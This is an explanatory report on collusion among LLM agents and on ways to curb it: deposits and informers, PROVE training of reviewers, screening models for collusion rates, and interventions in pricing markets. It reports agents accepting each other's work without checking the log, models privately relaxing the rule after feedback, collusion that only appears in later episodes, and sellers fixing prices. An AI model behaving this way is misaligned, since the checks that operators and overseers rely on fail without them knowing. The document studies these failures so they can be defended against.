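Liu and colleagues tested different deposits with three models, in a system that paid 100 per completed task. With no deposit, all three always colluded. At the setting that makes a model's replies most predictable, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 2,000. At the most random setting tested, collusion fell close to zero in all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. Removing the informer's reward raised GPT-5.4's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 from 53% to 67%.

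The agents do not seem to have followed the theory closely. In the worst case, two colluders take all 1,000 tasks, and the formula requires a deposit of 500 times the profit per task. A deposit of 2,000 is large enough only if the profit per task is 4 or less. The agents may have reacted to the prospect of losing money without working out whether informing would pay.

In another test of this system, with ten agents, two colluders blocked the others' way and cut the share of completed tasks from 70.5% to 62.3%. A report by one colluder restored it, but the researchers had decided beforehand that this agent would inform, so the test doesn't show whether agents would choose to do so.

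Colluders can respond by demanding deposits of their own, which a traitor forfeits, so the system hides the informer's identity. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. But anonymity offers little protection in a pair, because if only two agents knew about the plan, the accused one knows who reported it.

### Training a reviewer to insist on evidence

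In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop colluding, whereas fines and deposits don't change the agents themselves. They used the game from Cahyono's partner-replacement experiment, in which agents may accept each other's work only after reading a complete log, but the log is too long to send.

They also show why it is hard to fix this game by punishing bad outcomes. Suppose a reviewer gets 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. If p is the share of work that is sound, accepting everything unread is the better strategy unless

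extra penalty ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty has to be harsher when the agents are better at their jobs. In the experiment, 87% of the work was sound, so the penalty would have to be at least 11 points. If 95% were sound, it would have to be 36.

The PROVE method, like Cahyono's penalty, targets the missing log instead. During training, a reviewer that has the complete log scores 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it scores 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, so rejecting unread work is always better than accepting it, however reliable the other agent is. The method also rewards agents for doing their own tasks correctly. After four rounds of training, task success was 87% with this reward and 81% without it.

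The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download, on 192 interactions. On new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, while task success barely changed. In a version of the game where the log could be sent, the model accepted about 92% of the work whose complete log it had received, the same as before training, so it had not learned to reject everything.

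The untrained model already had the rule but often relaxed it in private notes. It wrote such a note 78% of the time after being told that a rejection was wrong, and 72% of those notes led it to accept in the next episode. The trained model wrote such notes 32% of the time, and 9% of them led it to accept in the next episode.

Training one agent did not stop its untrained partner from accepting work without checking the log. When the two worked together, the trained agent did this in 8.5% of its verdicts and the untrained one in 69%. Pairing therefore still matters after training, because one trained reviewer could block most unchecked work if every change needs both reviewers' approval.

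The training also worked with a reworded rule and with shorter or longer messages, but Luo and colleagues tested it only in this game. It requires a rule for which software can check the evidence, such as "approve only after the tests pass". A rule that depends on the reviewer's judgment of whether a design is good would not qualify.

### Choosing a model instead of training one

An operator that can't train a model may still be able to choose a less collusive one. Luo and colleagues compared their trained model with ten models used as released, using published runs of the same game and tasks.

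| Model | Task success | Collusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.5% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B trained with PROVE | 87.0% | 1% |

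Selecting Gemma instead of Claude Opus 4.6 would cut collusion from 82% to 14% and lower task success by only 5.5 percentage points. But the operator has to test for collusion specifically, because one that looked only at task success would choose Opus. An operator that upgraded from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 would probably get more collusion.

The screening test also has to be long enough to detect behavior that appears only in later episodes. No untrained Qwen3.6 agent accepted work without the log in the first episode, but every one had done so by the sixth, so they would all have passed a one-episode test.

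A good result in one setting also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the second-lowest collusion rate among the released models in this table, and DeepSeek V4 Flash has a much higher one. But in Lee's pricing game, sellers running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite colluded far more than those running on a DeepSeek Flash model. The trained model's 1% may not carry over to other settings either, because it comes from the game in which the model was trained.

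### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No study seems to have compared screening, pairing, penalties and training in the same environment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closest, testing three interventions in a market of two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers.

The first was a warning in the sellers' instructions, which lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. The second charged sellers expected damages that grew with their overcharge, and it brought prices close to the competitive level. Garra based the damages on a theory by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price an established cartel sets. The cartel risks the same fine whatever it charges, whereas damages make each further price increase more costly.

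The third intervention added another active seller, which Garra calls a random entrant. It had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level calculated for the larger market. In this market, then, changing the group's composition lowered prices more than the penalty did. But an operator would need to find or fund such a seller, and its rivals might not stay in business at those prices.

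The sellers also colluded less to begin with than those in many pricing experiments. Without any intervention, sellers told to protect their profits charged more than the competitive price in 76% of runs, but more than the monopoly price in only about 5%. When the instructions encouraged sellers to try lower prices, their average price was already below the competitive level.

### What the designer has to control

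| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Written ban | Access to the agents' instructions, and models that obey |
| Fines | A way to detect collusion, and the power to collect |
| Deposits | Owners who will put up money, and an honest judge of reports |
| Training | Access to the model's weights, and evidence that software can check |
| Vetting | Control over admission, and a realistic test |
| Pairing | Control over who meets whom, and enough suitable agents |

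A company that runs all its own agents can use any of these measures, although it can train a model only if it has access to the weights. It should usually start by changing the rewards, because a new reviewer under the old rewards has the same reason to collude as the previous one. In Cahyono's game, agents almost never accepted faulty work once the complete log could get through.

A marketplace whose sellers bring their own agents can't retrain those agents or stop their owners from demanding higher profits. In the auction experiment, that kind of pressure cancelled out the effect of monitoring and message limits. But the marketplace controls who may enter and, often, who deals with whom, so it can still use vetting and pairing.

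Controlling admission also makes some of the other measures possible. A marketplace can require a deposit for entry and suspend sellers that refuse to pay a fine. In the Gujarat audits, the researchers combined the two approaches by changing both who chose the auditors and how the auditors were paid.
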